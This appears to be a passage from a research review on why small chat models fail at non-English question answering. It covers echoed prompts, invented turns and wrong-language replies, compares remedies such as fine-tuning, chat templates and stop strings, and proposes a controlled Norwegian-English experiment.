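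A Bangla study shows that small models can fail at unfamiliar formats and improve with training. In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 3,356 formal letters and dialogues. When asked for a letter requesting leave from school, Llama 3.2 3B wrote disjointed text about an unrelated subject before training and a correctly laid out letter afterwards. GPT-4.1 scored the outputs for structure, consistent politeness and relevance, and the four models' average score rose from 3.15 to 8.30 out of 10.

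Shuvo and colleagues warn that "format unfamiliarity" may explain part of the poor zero-shot performance, because the models hadn't been trained on that kind of prompt. Another of their experiments supports this. When they described the required layout more explicitly to five models, without training them, human ratings for structure rose from 1.85 to 4.20 out of 5. Fine-tuned models reached 4.72. But the five prompted models were different from the fine-tuned ones, and most were much larger, so it is unclear how much of the small models' improvement a better prompt could have achieved.

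Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*. They tested three base models on 1,000 requests that called for answers in Nepali written with Latin letters. One prompt used a template with labelled sections, and the other contained only the request. A script then flagged four kinds of output.

| Model and prompt | Mostly English | Copied a line of the prompt | Repeated lines | Empty |
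|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, template | 543 | 135 | 24 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bare request | 641 | 22 | 110 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, template | 923 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, bare request | 608 | 3 | 29 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 2B, template | 830 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, bare request | 877 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning, range of nine runs | 0–2 | 4–20 | 0–2 | 0 |

The template reduced loops in Llama 3.2 but increased copying sixfold, so measuring only one of these would lead to the wrong conclusion about which prompt was better. Qwen2.5 returned 91 empty responses without the template and none with it. Many of the English outputs may have been reasonable, because the prompts didn't tell the models to answer in Nepali.

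The language of the instruction also mattered. With the template, Llama 3.2 copied the prompt in 121 of its responses to the 500 Romanized Nepali instructions (24.2%), but in only 14 of its responses to the 500 English ones (2.8%). The two sets contained different requests, but a gap this large is good evidence that an unfamiliar language can make a model echo its prompt.

Fine-tuning on 9,000 examples almost eliminated these failures. The script also flagged 10 copies among the reference answers, so some of the 4 to 20 that remained per run were probably legitimate. The results show that training can remove prompt echoes in a language other than English. But these were base models, and fewer than half of the requests included any input text, so the results don't measure how often a chat model echoes a question about an article.

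### How much training is enough, and what it can damage

A very small training set can be enough to teach a model to answer questions. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained four base models, three of them small, on English questions about facts such as where a town is. Accuracy was at or near its peak with 60 examples, and using 960 or more often reduced it. But the test allowed only 16 tokens of output and accepted any response that contained the right answer, so a model could have answered correctly and then started inventing a new question without losing credit. Sixty examples may therefore be too few to teach a model to stop after answering, even if they are enough to get the right answer from it.

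The Bangla models needed more training data. Their scores kept rising as Shuvo and colleagues increased the data from a quarter of the set to all of it, with the largest jump at half. The two findings are compatible because formal letters are longer and more varied than the name of a country. A short answer from an article is presumably closer to the factual questions, but nobody has established the minimum amount of training data for that task in a language other than English.

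If no suitable examples exist, a larger model can write them. *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from 5 Examples* (2025) describes generating questions and answers from passages in the target language, guided by a few real examples in that language, or by English examples if there are none. The generated data needs checking, because a model trained on it could learn its mistakes.

Fine-tuning doesn't always remove invalid responses. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave invalid responses 22.55% of the time in one set of tests. Training on data from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, lowered the rate to 13.16%, and adding Wikipedia text to the training data lowered it to 12.01%. The most likely explanation is that the training data didn't closely match the answers the tests required.

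Training on new facts can also make a model forget old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

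They found two effective remedies. The first is to update only the model's attention layers, which let it learn the format but almost none of the new facts, and left accuracy on the old ones at 93%. The second adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the training examples + λ × difference from an earlier copy's predictions

The earlier copy is the same model after one pass through the known facts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training.

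These experiments supplied no articles in the prompt. If an article containing the answer is there, the model can copy the answer and may have less need to store it, so the damage could be smaller. Training examples whose answers aren't in the article seem riskier, because they could teach the model to answer from something other than the article. It would be sensible to check for such examples before fine-tuning, and to include some questions for which the correct response is that the article doesn't contain the answer.

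People who want a model to write better Norwegian might instead train it further on ordinary Norwegian text. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* that this kind of training can weaken a model's ability to chat. They trained two small chat models and one larger one on text in languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Tamil, without the chat template because ordinary text has no speakers. They then blended each adapted model with its original and copied back the original weights for the template's special tokens, which include the markers for the start and end of a turn. This restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions, though they tested this mostly in English and didn't count responses that failed to stop.

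### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Failures it can reduce | Effect on the model's output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chat template | Invented turns and echoes caused by unfamiliar markers | Removes the failure | No help to a model that never learned to stop |
| Stop string | Invented turns that begin with a predictable label | Hides the failure | Can cut off or delete a good answer |
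| Trimming the output | Surplus text with a regular pattern | Hides the failure | Can delete part of the answer |
| Worked examples | Output that misses the request | Removes it while the examples are in the prompt | Longer prompts and more text to copy |
| Different instruction language | Echoes, wrong-language replies and unreadable answers | Removes them in some models | Can make another model worse |
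| Fine-tuning | Failure to stop, wrong format and poor output in one language | Removes the failure if the training data suits the task | New factual errors or loss of other abilities |

Checking the template first makes sense because it takes almost no effort and a mistake there can undermine every other remedy. Fine-tuning a model to compensate for a wrong template may succeed, but the model will then work properly only with that template.

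None of these remedies is specific to false refusals. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, a reassuring system prompt removed most of Llama 2 Chat's false refusals. Stop strings and trimming can't help, because a refusal contains no answer to recover.

Trimming a model's output can hide its errors from users. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes a French dialogue system with a filter that deletes unfinished sentences, stage directions and unwanted English translations. In one example, the model asked in French whether the weather was terrible, translated its question into English, and began to answer it with "Oui" ("Yes"). The filter could reduce this to the French question, so the user would not know that the model had started to write both sides of the conversation. If the first message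 is in the wrong language, the system sends the same request again. That can work with sampling, but greedy decoding would normally return the same message.

Hiding a failure is often good enough for the user. If the model writes "På fredag. Spørsmål: Hvor mange arbeidere er med?" ("On Friday. Question: How many workers are taking part?"), the stop string "Spørsmål:" removes the invented question and leaves the correct answer. But if the model repeats the original question before answering, as in "Spørsmål: Når åpner veien igjen? Svar: På fredag." ("Question: When does the road reopen? Answer: On Friday."), the same stop string ends the output immediately and the user gets a blank response. It would also miss an invented question labelled "Question:" or one with no label.

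Researchers can test whether a remedy has changed the model's behaviour by switching off the cleaning and checking whether the model produces its end-of-turn token straight after the answer more often than before. If only the cleaned output has improved, the failure is still there and may return when someone changes the prompt, the labels or the software.

### An experiment that would isolate language

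None of these experiments shows how much of the problem is due to the article's language. The Nepali study comes closest to showing the effect of the instructions' language, but it used different requests in each language. A better experiment would give one small chat model the same articles and questions, translated into each language, and keep the template, decoding settings and stop rule fixed.

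For Norwegian and English, half the articles should originally be Norwegian and half English. Translated text can be slightly unnatural, and if all the Norwegian articles were translations, the researchers couldn't separate this effect from that of the language. Speakers of both languages should check that each question has the same answer in both versions. The instruction should vary separately from the article and question, which gives four prompts for each item:

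| Instruction | Article and question |
|---|---|
| English | English |
| English | Norwegian |
| Norwegian | English |
| Norwegian | Norwegian |

Each prompt should also specify the language of the answer, so that a reply in English to a Norwegian question is clearly an error. Generation should end only at the end-of-turn token or a generous length limit, without stop strings, and the output should not be trimmed. People who don't know which prompt produced an output can then label its failures.

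Norwegian articles usually contain more tokens than English ones, so a difference in failure rates could come from prompt length. The researchers could test this by adding harmless sentences to some of the English articles until they match the Norwegian ones in token count. If the longer English prompts fail as often as the Norwegian ones, length is the better explanation.

Using the same items in both languages also makes the comparison more informative. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 10 lead to an invented turn in both languages, 30 only in Norwegian and 10 only in English, giving rates of 8% in Norwegian and 4% in English. The evidence for a difference between the languages comes from the 40 questions with different results. If language made no difference, these should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in only about 2 in 1,000 experiments.

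Because the model's weights are public, the researchers could also directly measure how likely it is to stop after an answer. They would put the correct answer, "På fredag." or "On Friday.", into the model's turn and read the probability it gives to the end-of-turn token next. This probability is *p* for the first answer, and measuring it requires no judge and no long outputs. Repeating the measurement after one invented question and answer would show whether *p* falls once a model has started inventing turns. Pant and colleagues measured how probable their models found the reference answers in a similar way, but left out the token that ends the response.

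Researchers could start by rerunning Gao and colleagues' zero-shot tests on parallel questions and saving the raw outputs. This would be inexpensive because much of the material already exists. The results would apply to the model and languages tested but might not hold for others. To find out whether the amount of Norwegian in pretraining causes a difference, researchers would need models that differ only in that amount, which would be far more expensive to produce.
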